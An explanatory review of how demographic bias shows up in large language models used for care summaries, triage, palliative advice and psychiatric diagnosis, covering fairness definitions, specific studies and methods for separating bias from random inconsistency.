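# Reducing bias in large language models used in care: what has been tried and what the evidence shows

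## What counts as bias when a language model is used in care?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer system that produces text using statistical patterns learned from a very large amount of existing text. Hospitals, councils and care homes have begun to use these models to summarise records, suggest how urgently a patient needs attention and answer questions from patients and their families. In this setting, bias means that a model treats people with the same needs differently because of a personal attribute such as sex, race, age or disability. Researchers define bias in several ways that do not always agree, and some differences in treatment are medically correct.

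### Where care services use these models

In social care, language models appeal mostly as a way to reduce paperwork. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), a press release of 20 November, lists as uses transcribing and summarising case notes, translating, searching complicated case histories and spotting gaps in support. The department also reports that in a pilot at Swindon Borough Council, an AI tool cut the time social workers took to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. The guidance itself, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), is non-statutory and covers children's and adults' services in England. Adoption began before the guidance was published. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*,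 report that dozens of English local authorities were piloting automated note-taking, and found that researchers had barely asked the public about it.

These tools make ordinary mistakes as well as biased ones. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype that wrote care notes from 40 recordings of real conversations in Austrian nursing homes. All the summaries contained something useful for the record, along with inaccurate or irrelevant material.

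Other uses are closer to clinical decisions. In triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* that rating one group as too urgent strains services, while rating another as not urgent enough delays its care. In mental health care, Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2026) worry in *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* that biased output could affect diagnosis, risk assessment and how clinicians talk to patients. Palliative care, which aims to keep seriously ill people comfortable, depends heavily on staff taking reports of pain seriously. Family carers may also consult a model directly, without a professional involved. *Same child, different risk*, a paper on childhood obesity, notes that researchers have explored these models as a resource for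 people looking after seriously ill children.

Bias matters in care because people receive services according to their assessed need. Rickman (2025) explains in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* that care managers judge how much help someone needs, and how soon, partly from the written record. A summary that omits a fall or understates a disability can therefore reduce the hours of care a person receives without anyone deciding that she should get less.

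The person concerned can seldom find out whether a summary of her case is biased. She may never see it, and she never sees the one the model would have produced had she been a man. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, a news item from the London School of Economics, says it remains unclear which models councils have deployed. Human review is the usual safeguard, and Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, warns of serious consequences where staff do not review the output properly. But a social worker reviews one summary at a time, and each may be accurate in what it includes, so the bias appears only when someone compares two summaries.

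### How a model gets its behaviour, and where one can intervene

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a vast body of text, and a training algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, known as weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. The model can also learn the habits of the people who wrote the text. If they tended to write more bluntly about men's illnesses than women's, the model can learn that pattern just as it can learn the rules of grammar. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions, or pairs of answers with the better one marked.

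After that the weights usually stay fixed, and the user steers the model with the prompt. In care, a prompt typically contains an instruction ("summarise this person's needs") and an input (the record). The model processes the prompt in layers, computing intermediate values, called its internal activity, before it produces the words of the answer.

Bias can enter or grow at any of these points, and people have tried to reduce it at all of them.

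| Where | What changes | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The mix of examples the model learns from, or how much each one counts | The developer, or whoever fine-tunes the model |
| Training | The weights, through further training towards fairer answers | The developer, or a user with an open model |
| Internal activity | The intermediate values while the model is running | Anyone with access to the model's internals |
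| Input | The record: software can strip out name and sex, or replace loaded wording | The care provider or its supplier |
| Instructions | The prompt, for example by adding a request to ignore stereotypes | The care provider or its supplier |

The right-hand column matters in practice. A council that buys a note-taking tool can probably alter the last two rows and nothing else.

Work on older medical algorithms uses a slightly different vocabulary. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) sorts remedies by whether they act on the design of the algorithm, the data before training (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing) or the output (post-processing). Post-processing often means recalibrating a risk score separately for each group. This carries over poorly to a language model that produces prose, because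 a paragraph has no single number to adjust.

### The same person with one attribute changed

Suppose Mrs Hall is 84 and lives alone. She has fallen twice this month and cannot wash without help. Her council uses a model to summarise her record and recommend whether she should have a home visit this week. Someone then copies the record and changes only "Mrs" to "Mr" and "she" to "he". The two versions form a counterfactual pair, and the obvious test of fairness is whether the model recommends a visit for Mr Hall but not for Mrs Hall.

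Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave this intuition its standard form. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every possible output $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take,

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the output (visit or no visit), $a$ is the actual value of the protected attribute $A$ (sex), $x$ is everything else on record, and $U$ is unobserved background facts about the person. The subscript on $\hat{Y}$ is the value of $A$ under which the model produces its output. The left side is the chance of a given output for Mrs Hall as she is, and the right side is the chance of the same output had she been a man. Fairness requires the two to be equal.

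Applying the definition to many people gives a number. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of fairness research, describes an "Unfairness Score", the fraction of individuals whose result would change if only their demographic information changed. The equivalent for care decisions is the flip rate, the share of counterfactual pairs in which the two versions get different decisions. If the decisions differ in 12 out of 100 pairs, the flip rate is 12%.

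Kusner and colleagues' definition requires more than swapping pronouns, because changing the attribute also changes whatever the attribute has caused. Suppose Mrs Hall's doctor took her pain less seriously because she is a woman, and so never referred her to a pain clinic. The imagined Mr Hall has the referral on his file in the full causal version, but not in the swapped version, where only the titles and pronouns change. Researchers who test language models generally run the swapped version because nobody has a causal model of a social worker's file. This test isolates what the model adds, but it cannot detect an injustice already in the record, so a model can pass it perfectly and still reproduce that injustice.

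The same paper shows why deleting the attribute, which the fairness literature calls "fairness through unawareness", doesn't guarantee fairness either. In its example, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices on car colour alone will overcharge that group. In a simple linear model, including race removes the unfairness, because the calculation can then separate a preference for red cars from aggressive driving. Something similar could happen with Mrs Hall. Even without her title, the file may still mention her late husband and her forty years as a school dinner lady, from which a model could infer that she is a woman.

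### Comparing groups

Other definitions look at whole groups and never at a pair. Group parity, which statisticians often call demographic parity, requires that a given decision occur at the same rate in each group:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

Under demographic parity, a model that recommends a home visit for 30% of the men on the council's list should also recommend one for 30% of the women. This is easy to check but can mislead in two ways. If a model favours the female version in ten pairs of otherwise identical records and the male version in ten others, its rates are equal even though sex changed the answer for twenty people. Equal rates can also leave some women without a visit they need, if the women on the list fall more often than the men. A variant called equality of opportunity addresses the second problem by comparing rates only among people who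 needed the visit.

Calibration concerns scores. Suppose the model rates each person's risk of another fall from 1 to 10. The score $S$ is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same rate of the real outcome $Y$, whatever their group:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = 1)$$

If 40 in 100 men who score 7 fall again, but 60 in 100 women with the same score do, then a 7 understates the danger to Mrs Hall. A council that sends visitors to everyone who scores 8 or more will miss women it ought to reach.

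Calibration requires a reliable record of what happened, which care services often lack. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest data, which reflect where the police were looking as much as who broke the law. A council that checks its model against "received home care" has a similar problem, because people who needed care but didn't get it are counted as not needing it. The group measures can also conflict, in which case a model that satisfies one must fail another.

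Theorists disagree about how far the individual and group definitions differ. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies the counterfactual definition also satisfies group parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies group parity can be trivially modified to satisfy the counterfactual definition. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), rejects this equivalence, arguing that a counterfactually fair predictor takes in the full set of a person's possible circumstances, regardless of which one is real. The difference is easier to see with the pronoun swap, which holds the rest of the file fixed. Men and women have different files to begin with, so a model can treat every swapped pair alike and still send visitors to more women than men. The flip rate and the group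 rates therefore measure different things, and a study that reports only one of them is incomplete.

### When the output is a paragraph

All these formulas suit outputs that are easy to compare, such as a yes-or-no answer, a score or an insurance premium. But two summaries of a care record often differ in harmless ways, so Rickman compares their content, using two terms.

Inclusion bias means that different facts appear for different groups. Mr Hall's summary mentions both falls, while Mrs Hall's mentions that she lives alone and enjoys visits from her daughter. Linguistic bias means that the same facts are worded differently for different groups. In the summaries, he "is unable to wash himself" and she "needs some assistance with personal care". Rickman found differences of both kinds in summaries by Google's Gemma but not in those by Meta's Llama 3 (both from 2024).

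Neither kind has to involve a false statement, so an accuracy check can miss both, but they can still cause harm. Following earlier work by Gallegos and colleagues, Rickman distinguishes representational harm, where the language about a group is unfair, from allocational harm, where the group gets worse treatment. A care summary can cause both, because the person who decides on the visit may have read little else.

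### Differences that are proper

Some differences between men and women belong in a model's output. A history of mastectomy or prostate cancer affects care, so a model that ignored sex altogether would be worse. Omar and colleagues accept that some distinctions between the sexes are clinically warranted, and caution that removing references to sex or race could remove information a clinician needs. Rickman left out records that mentioned sex-specific body parts or domestic violence, because changing the pronouns would have made the situations no longer comparable. This keeps the comparison clean but excludes the cases where sex matters most.

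A model can also show bias by getting the size of a real difference wrong. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* looked at 15 heart and circulatory conditions known to affect men and women at different rates. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o each invent 15,000 patient cases, then compared the proportions of men and women with US national data. GPT-4 produced too many men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by 30% on average. An accurate set of cases would also have been unbalanced, so detecting the bias required outside figures on who gets these diseases.

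*Large Language Model Biases in Healthcare*, a scoping review, reports that most studies assume equal results across groups are desirable in themselves. But treating every disparity as bias risks mistaking real inequality between groups for a fault in the model, so the reviewers want researchers to check parity and accuracy together. In Mrs Hall's case, the two versions should get the same answer unless being a woman changes what she needs after two falls. If it does, for example because of a higher risk of osteoporosis, the difference between the answers should match the evidence in direction and size.

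### How much of the research measures bias, and how much tests a remedy

Most evaluations of medical language models do not include a test for bias. Gupta and colleagues searched the literature from 2017 to June 2025 and found 278 studies that explicitly assessed it. Another 757 met the review's other criteria but reported no such assessment, so about 27% of the combined total assessed bias. In psychiatry, the share was about 12% (21 of 180).

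Studies that test for bias usually find it. In the scoping review, 59 of 76 papers reported bias. Omar and colleagues, who covered peer-reviewed work from January 2018 to July 2024, found it reported in 22 of 24 studies, including 15 of the 16 on gender and 10 of the 11 on race or ethnicity.

The review's count of 22 out of 24 studies finding bias may be too high. Its own table of results lists three studies with no discernible or no significant bias and a fourth with "minimal bias", but a count of 22 allows only two exceptions. Two of those three studies are on race, so at most nine of the eleven studies on race found bias, not ten. Several of the 24 have little to do with care, such as one on advice to students and another on legal text. The models are mostly GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the much older BERT family, which leaves out everything released since mid-2024. Omar and colleagues also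 warn that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. The safest reading is that bias turned up often in these older models, across many kinds of task, but the count doesn't show how large it was.

Only seven of the 24 studies (29%) tried to reduce bias, and Omar and colleagues report that disparities shrank in six of them. The seven are less encouraging when examined individually. Four changed the prompt. One of these used GPT-3.5 to write more varied teaching cases, and two dealt with general social stereotypes in GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The fourth was on medical advice from GPT-4, and the review's table lists its result as a possible age bias, not a reduction in bias. The other three studies applied debiasing algorithms to models of the BERT family, which mostly classify text or fill in missing words. The largest effect the review quotes, a 63.9% fall in measured gender bias,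 comes from this group. None of the seven tried to make a summary of a care record fairer.

If the 29% held across the literature that Gupta and colleagues searched, roughly 8 in 100 studies of medical language models would have tested a remedy. This estimate is loose because the two reviews cover different years and databases.

There is more evidence on remedies for older kinds of medical AI, chiefly programs that predict an outcome such as death in hospital or readmission. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 such studies and found that 86% reported success. The review came out in June 2026, but its search deliberately stopped at the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so it is no guide to language models, though its weaknesses are still instructive. The studies defined success in their own ways, with no common threshold. All 35 relied on group measures, and none used a counterfactual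 measure, which would show whether a particular patient would have had a different answer as a member of another group. No study tested its remedy in a working clinical setting. Reviewers have begun to catalogue remedies for language models too. Besides Omar and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues recorded the remedies that studies proposed or tested, including more diverse training data and continued human oversight. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* is a protocol for a systematic review that is also meant to catalogue reported remedies, including data augmentation and correction of the finished output.

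## What differences have been found in long-term, palliative and emergency care?

In separate experiments, models have left illnesses out of older women's care summaries, recommended emergency care for young men but not for young women with the same headache, and answered questions about dying patients differently according to ethnicity. The size of these differences varied widely between models, and some models showed none. Rickman's study is the closest to everyday social care because it used a council's own records.

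### What a summary leaves out

Rickman began with the files of 3,046 older people receiving care from a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. A social worker had written a short description of the person's needs as part of each assessment. Rickman kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words and had Llama 3 write a second version of each with the person's sex swapped. A program then checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and words per sentence. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The average age was 82.5.

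The small forms of Gemma (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion) summarised both versions, as did two 2019 models included for comparison, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each of the four models wrote summaries at six length settings, for a total of 29,616 (617 × 2 × 4 × 6). Rickman compared the summaries about men with those about women by sentiment, theme and individual word.

Sentiment tools score how positive or negative a text is. Rickman tried three on the original records and dropped one because it scored the male and female versions of the same text differently, which would have added its own bias. The other two both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. This can disadvantage women, because a more positive care summary can make a person's needs look smaller. But the two tools' scores barely correlated (0.09), and neither tool was built for care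 records, so the sentiment result is weak evidence on its own.

Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex. It used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, a difference of about 5%. For mental health the difference was about 8%. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, or roughly 10 and 7.5 times per 100 summaries. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "despite" more for women (753 times, against 478 for men), often to introduce how well a woman was coping.

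In one pair, both summaries describe the same 84-year-old living alone, under the invented name of Smith. In one, Mr Smith has a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while in the other, Mrs Smith, despite her limitations, "is independent and able to maintain her personal care". A manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose Mr Smith.

In another pair of summaries, Mr Smith goes into hospital after a fall and receives treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while Mrs Smith has "subsequent health complications". The model could have left out her diagnoses or invented his. To find out which, Rickman searched every record and summary for 54 medical terms. In almost 1.6 million checks, she found 18 cases where a summary contained a term missing from the record, 11 in summaries of women and 7 in summaries of men. Invention was too rare to explain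 the extra detail about men, so Gemma must have been omitting detail about women. The search covered only diagnoses, so it would not catch a summary that wrongly described someone as independent.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women in sentiment, themes or words. The two older models showed some differences, though not always in the same direction as Gemma's. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, while BART used it 18 times for women and never for men. BART also ended one woman's summary with a sentence about her "unwise decisions", which the man's summary lacked. "Unwise" appeared too rarely for a statistical test to detect a difference (12 times for women, 5 for men), but as Rickman points out in an earlier working paper, one such sentence could change how a professional treats her.

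The Gemma result is probably not a fluke. In the working paper, Rickman repeated the analysis on about 400 artificial case notes and again found differences in Gemma and none in Llama 3. It is less clear how far the result extends. The notes were short, whereas a real file can cover decades, and the study includes no model released after 2024. Llama 3 may also do less well on other tasks, since Rickman cites another team that found higher gender bias in it when it summarised material from Wikipedia. Most importantly, Rickman studied only the text of the summaries and did not test whether care managers who read Gemma's would offer women less help.

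### The same headache, a different referral

Differences are easier to see in emergency care because the output is a recommendation. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same description of symptoms: two weeks of constant headache that painkillers don't relieve, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Only the last sentence varied, giving the patient's age and, in most versions, sex. Each model had to return a diagnosis, a severity score and one of three actions (emergency department, doctor's appointment or self-care). Wong ran each of the seven versions 30 times on each model, for a total of 630 trials. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency department.

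| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

For 25-year-old patients, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended emergency care for 29 of 30 men and 2 of 30 women. For 65-year-olds, the gap disappeared in all three models. The evidence is weakest for Gemini, which recommended emergency care for 7 men and no women at age 25. If sex made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred experiments (p = 0.011). This result is less decisive than the figure in Wong's abstract.

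Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), in which pressure rises inside the skull without a tumour or other known cause. It affects five to nine women for every man, and most of those women are of childbearing age. On Wong's account, the model infers IIH from a woman's sex and age, and recommends an appointment because doctors usually manage IIH outside hospital. For a man, it is more likely to mention a possible tumour or other mass, which calls for an emergency scan. Claude's answers about 25-year-olds fit this explanation well. All of them mentioned IIH, but 29 of the 30 answers about men also listed a possible mass.

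Other results fit the diagnosis explanation less well. GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed IIH in 20 of the 30 women aged 25 but recommended emergency care for only two, so at least eight women got the less urgent recommendation without the diagnosis that is supposed to explain it. Gemini mentioned a possible mass in 26 of its 30 answers about young women but sent none of them to the emergency department. The diagnosis probably explains part of the gap, and something else about being a young woman explains the rest.

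### When base rates justify a difference

A base rate is how common a condition is in a group, before anyone considers the individual's symptoms. Doctors are right to use base rates, so it is reasonable to suspect IIH more strongly in a woman of 25 than in a man of 25. Whether she can safely wait is a separate question, which depends on what waiting would cost her:

$$\text{expected harm of waiting} = \sum_{d} P(d \mid \text{symptoms, age, sex}) \times H(d)$$

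Here $d$ is a possible cause, $P$ is its probability for this patient, and $H(d)$ is the harm that delay would do if $d$ were the cause. The patient's sex shifts some of the probability from a mass to IIH. Untreated IIH can permanently destroy a person's sight, so $H$ is large for both conditions. If delay did little harm in IIH, this shift would lower the total sharply and justify a less urgent referral, but with both harms large it should change the total much less.

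Claude diagnosed IIH in 26 of 30 women aged 38, who are still in the group most prone to the condition, and recommended emergency care for all 30. It is hard to see why IIH would be a reason to wait at 25 but not at 38. This counts against one possible defence of the models, that the harm of waiting is just above the threshold for emergency care in men and just below it in women, so a small real difference produces opposite recommendations nearly every time.

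The models most likely used a true fact about frequency to judge urgency, which can't be judged from frequency alone. Wong could not confirm this because no clinicians judged the cases, so the women's rate may be too low or the men's too high. The models also described many of the appointments they recommended for women with phrases such as "urgent evaluation", and a same-day appointment is very different from one next month. Wong tested only one set of symptoms and used the cheaper models that a triage service would be likely to run, so the result may not hold for those companies' most capable models.

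Base rates also complicate the findings on childhood obesity. In *Same child, different risk*, researchers asked seven models which of two 10-year-olds was more likely to become obese. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 and three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Qwen-3.5 Plus. The two children differed in sex, race, family income or whether they lived in a town or the country, and the question stated that all else was equal. The researchers asked each question once without a risk factor and once with one that both children shared, such as short sleep or obese parents. These questions, along with some neutral ones about a single child, produced 1,638 answers.

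Where the children shared a risk factor, the models named the child from the poorer family in 40 of 42 comparisons and never named the richer one. Six of the seven models named the Black child over the White child on most of the six health topics. The seventh, ChatGPT, rated the two equal every time. Both patterns match real statistics, since obesity is more common among poor children in many countries, and among Black and Hispanic children in the United States.

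But those statistics largely reflect differences in food, money and surroundings, and in the question everything else was equal. When two children eat the same food and get the same exercise, group averages are much less useful for predicting either child's risk. The models' answers presented a risk that comes from a child's circumstances as a trait of the child. This was especially marked when the question mentioned obese parents in the context of inherited risk. A parent who reads such an answer could conclude that a child's weight depends on race.

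The wording of the question partly explains why models chose one child over the other, since "which child" prompts them to pick one. DeepSeek and Gemini never answered "equal" in any of the 36 comparisons with a shared risk factor. ChatGPT's equal ratings do not necessarily show better reasoning. The researchers suggest that its developer may have trained it to avoid distinguishing between races at all, which would be unhelpful when the difference matters.

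The models differed on whether they picked the rural or the urban child, so a family's answer would depend on which app they used. According to the abstract, Western models picked the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, but the detailed results don't support this split. Qwen, a Chinese model, picked the rural child on all six topics.

### Advice that changes with the patient's identity

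For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of questions designed to draw out bias, the Palliative Care Adversarial Dataset. It contains 100 questions built on a prejudiced assumption, such as whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they have a higher pain threshold, and 84 counterfactual pairs that vary the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. The questions cover access to care, pain relief, end-of-life planning and where a person wishes to die. The team put them to OpenAI's GPT-4o in July 2024. Because much of what clinicians and families ask a model has no single correct answer, three palliative care doctors, two in Montreal and one in London, graded every reply.

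The three doctors recorded bias in 33% of their gradings for the loaded questions and 26% of those for the pairs. The most common fault in answers to the loaded questions was failing to challenge the assumption. One question asked whether patients over 85 with cancer pain should see a specialist, given that pain is a natural part of ageing. GPT-4o correctly recommended the referral but agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing, which the researchers regard as untrue.

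For the pairs, the doctors were most often concerned that an answer might lead someone to withhold treatment. In one pair, a dying patient is in a lot of pain and the user asks whether to prescribe opioids. GPT-4o answered yes for both the White and the Hispanic patient. For the White patient, it also named suitable drugs and explained how to adjust the dose. For the Hispanic patient, it discussed cultural factors and possible fears of addiction instead. A doctor could follow either answer and prescribe properly, but only the first gives practical help. All three graders judged the pair biased, and two saw a risk that treatment would be withheld.

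The doctors agreed much less often elsewhere. At least one doctor saw bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority did in only 15%. They often disagreed even on whether the two answers in a pair should differ, with agreement beyond chance of just 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Akhras and colleagues prefer the 57% figure because they consider a bias visible to any trained clinician a concern. The 15% figure is the safer estimate of bias that most specialists would recognise. The team reran the questions in 2026 and got answers with a similar overall meaning, but they used the same model, so the study doesn't show how newer models would do.

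A count of bad answers can also miss a difference between groups altogether. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) tested the May 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and a GPT-4 system that Stanford's hospitals use. Specialists in LGBTQIA+ health helped write the 38 prompts, of which 21 mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 17 did not. Depending on the model, reviewers judged 43% to 62% of the answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned such an identity and 47% to 65% when it did not, so by this measure LGBTQIA+ patients fared no worse than others.

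The kinds of error differed, though. The typical mistake without an identity term was misquoting a clinical guideline, but when a term was included, the answers were more likely to be illogical or to rest on a stereotype. One model advised a transgender man to freeze his sperm before starting testosterone, although transgender men do not produce sperm. Claude 3 Haiku cited a man's "multiple male sexual partners" as one reason to consider Covid-19 when he had a runny nose and a cough. A gay man with a cold was asked to "be honest" about his symptoms, but this request did not appear when the word "gay" was left out.

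Some of this happened because the models gave too much weight to any detail in the prompt, especially one near the beginning. When the notes for a student's sports check-up mentioned an interest in a cardiology career, GPT-4o gave that interest as a reason for a heart test. Mentioning a patient's sexual orientation in the first line of a record can distort an answer in the same way, and the stereotypes attached to it make the results more harmful. Chang and colleagues cite a large study of emergency cases in which models recommended mental health interventions for LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically appropriate.

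The models also failed to take identity into account when it was relevant. None of them suggested doxycycline, an antibiotic that can prevent some sexually transmitted infections, for a bisexual man whose circumstances called for it. The study was small and ran each prompt only once, and the three people who judged the answers had also written the prompts. It is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes these models made than of how often they made them.

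### Unclear cases in mental health

Psychiatric diagnosis depends heavily on interpretation, so it is a useful area for studying when personal attributes begin to affect diagnosis. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short case descriptions and had ten models from five families diagnose each one. Half described textbook anorexia, and the other half described similar symptoms in vaguer terms, so that other explanations, such as depression, were also plausible. Each description opened with the patient's sex, race, age, income, command of English and place of residence. The clinical text was identical within each matched pair.

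The models diagnosed anorexia in almost every textbook case, whatever the patient's race or sex. In the vague cases the rate fell to about 24%, and race and sex had a large influence. The odds of being diagnosed with major depression were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients with identically worded symptoms, and 9.6 times as high for Latino patients. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the difference in rates is smaller than these figures suggest, though still very large. If 40% of White patients received the diagnosis, six times the odds would mean that about 80% of Black patients did.

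In McCalla and colleagues' experiment, women had less than half the odds of men of receiving an anorexia diagnosis from the models (odds ratio 0.43). This is the reverse of the usual stereotype and of what one would expect if the models simply echoed the medical literature. *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* collected 30 published descriptions of patients with eating disorders, and 28 were about women. The models may have learned from warnings about missed anorexia in men and now overcorrect, but the experiment was designed to detect a difference and cannot explain it.

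A person's history can have a similar effect to their identity. In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose the intended diagnosis every time. Meta's Llama did so in only 62.5% of cases describing obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the rest, all of which mentioned sexual trauma, it chose post-traumatic stress disorder.

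This group of studies provides less evidence on disability. Rickman's counts of the word "disabled" compare how a model describes disabled men and women, so they can't show whether it treats disabled people worse than others. One of the pairs is also hard to score, because Mr Smith is described as "a disabled individual" and Mrs Smith as "a wheelchair user", which is more informative. Akhras and colleagues compared cancer with dementia, heart failure and other long-term illnesses, and found no significant difference in bias between diagnosis, age and ethnicity. They left disability itself to later research.

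### What a remedy would have to change

An accuracy check can miss bias in triage as easily as in a summary, because IIH is a sensible diagnosis to consider in a young woman with those symptoms. A check for offensive wording would be little better. *Same child, different risk* found no stigmatising language in any of the 126 answers to neutral questions, yet the same models readily named the Black child as the one at risk. The harm usually comes from which facts a model selects, how much weight it gives them and what it recommends as a result.

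A remedy also has to work on unclear cases. Testing the ten psychiatric models only on textbook anorexia would have shown no bias to remove. Summarising a care record is similar to an unclear case, because the model has to leave out most of the record and can do so in many acceptable ways.

A fixed correction in favour of one group would also be unsafe. An instruction to emphasise women's disabilities more might improve Gemma's summaries, but it would introduce a bias into Llama 3's, where Rickman found none. Anyone applying a remedy first needs to measure bias in the particular model, on the task it will do.

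Reducing bias means changing how a personal attribute affects the decision, and the right change depends on the task. A care summary should include the same diagnoses and difficulties whether the person is Mr or Mrs Smith. In triage, Wong recommends that models assess urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis, so that a patient's sex can still inform the list of possible causes without lowering her priority. In LGBTQIA+ health, the models also lacked or failed to use necessary information. Forcing every pair of answers to match would have removed the request to "be honest", but it would also have prevented the models from giving the bisexual man advice suited to his risks.

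## How can bias be told apart from a model's ordinary inconsistency?

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks each word partly at random from the likely options. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, describe a model that twice received the same account of a patient whose test results suggested heart damage, and recommended intensive care only once. If one version had described a man and the other a woman, the difference would have looked like sex bias.

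The instability floor is how often a model changes its answer when given the same input again. A flip rate, which is how often the answer changes between two versions of a case that describe different people, means little without it, because some of the answers would have changed even if both versions had described the same person.

### Flips that would have happened anyway

Suppose Mrs Hall's council tests its model on 1,000 counterfactual pairs, and the recommendation on a home visit differs in 120 of them, a flip rate of 12%. The council then runs 1,000 records twice with nothing changed, and the recommendation differs in 90. Most of the 120 flips are therefore probably ordinary inconsistency. The 30 extra flips are fairly weak evidence of bias, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 100.

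It doesn't follow that sex made little difference. Say the model recommends a visit for Mrs Hall with probability $p_0$ and for Mr Hall with probability $p_1$. Two runs on her record will disagree with probability $f_0 = 2p_0(1-p_0)$, which is her floor, and his floor $f_1$ has the same form. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \frac{f_0 + f_1}{2} + (p_1 - p_0)^2$$

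If the model recommends a visit in 50% of runs for her and 60% for him, the floors (how often two runs on the same version disagree) are 50% and 48%, and the expected flip rate between versions is 50%. The ten-point disadvantage raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor, because the increase equals the square of the difference between the two probabilities (0.1² = 0.01). Measuring the floor on only one version can be more misleading. With probabilities of 70% for her and 80% for him, the flip rate is 38% but her floor is 42%, so a biased model would seem to change its answer less often when the patient's sex changes than when nothing changes.

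The direction of the flips is more informative than their number. Random changes should fall equally on both groups, so about 60 of the 120 flips should disadvantage women and about 60 should disadvantage men. Suppose instead that only the man gets a visit in 80 flips and only the woman does in 40. The directional ratio is the number of flips that disadvantage one group divided by the number that disadvantage the other, here 80 ÷ 40 = 2.0. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 2,000 tests. This split means women get 40 fewer visits per 1,000 records, a bias of 4 percentage points. If a 4-point shift were spread evenly over every case, it would add fewer than two flips per 1,000, so a council that only counted flips would almost certainly miss it.

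This comparison, called McNemar's test, needs only one run of each version but many cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a bias that shifted every case by ten points in the same direction, and the test detected it 15% of the time with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. When half the cases shifted one way and half the other, the test detected the bias only 5% of the time with 300 cases, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. A model that refers too few women with chest pain and too few men with depression could therefore pass the test, unless someone runs each case repeatedly and examines the cases separately. Wong ran each version of the headache case repeatedly, and the largest gaps are too wide for inconsistency to explain.

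### How often clinical models change their answers

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured a model's baseline inconsistency with FairMedAgent, a test program that takes a model through a patient's whole visit, from triage and tests to prescribing and writing up. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times on a model that the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared every pair of runs of the same case on six yes-or-no decisions. The answers differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%, but the rate depended heavily on the decision.

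| Decision | Instability floor |
|---|---|
| Move the patient to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer the patient | 7.5% |
| Rate the case as highly urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit the patient to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution with a controlled drug | 17.9% |

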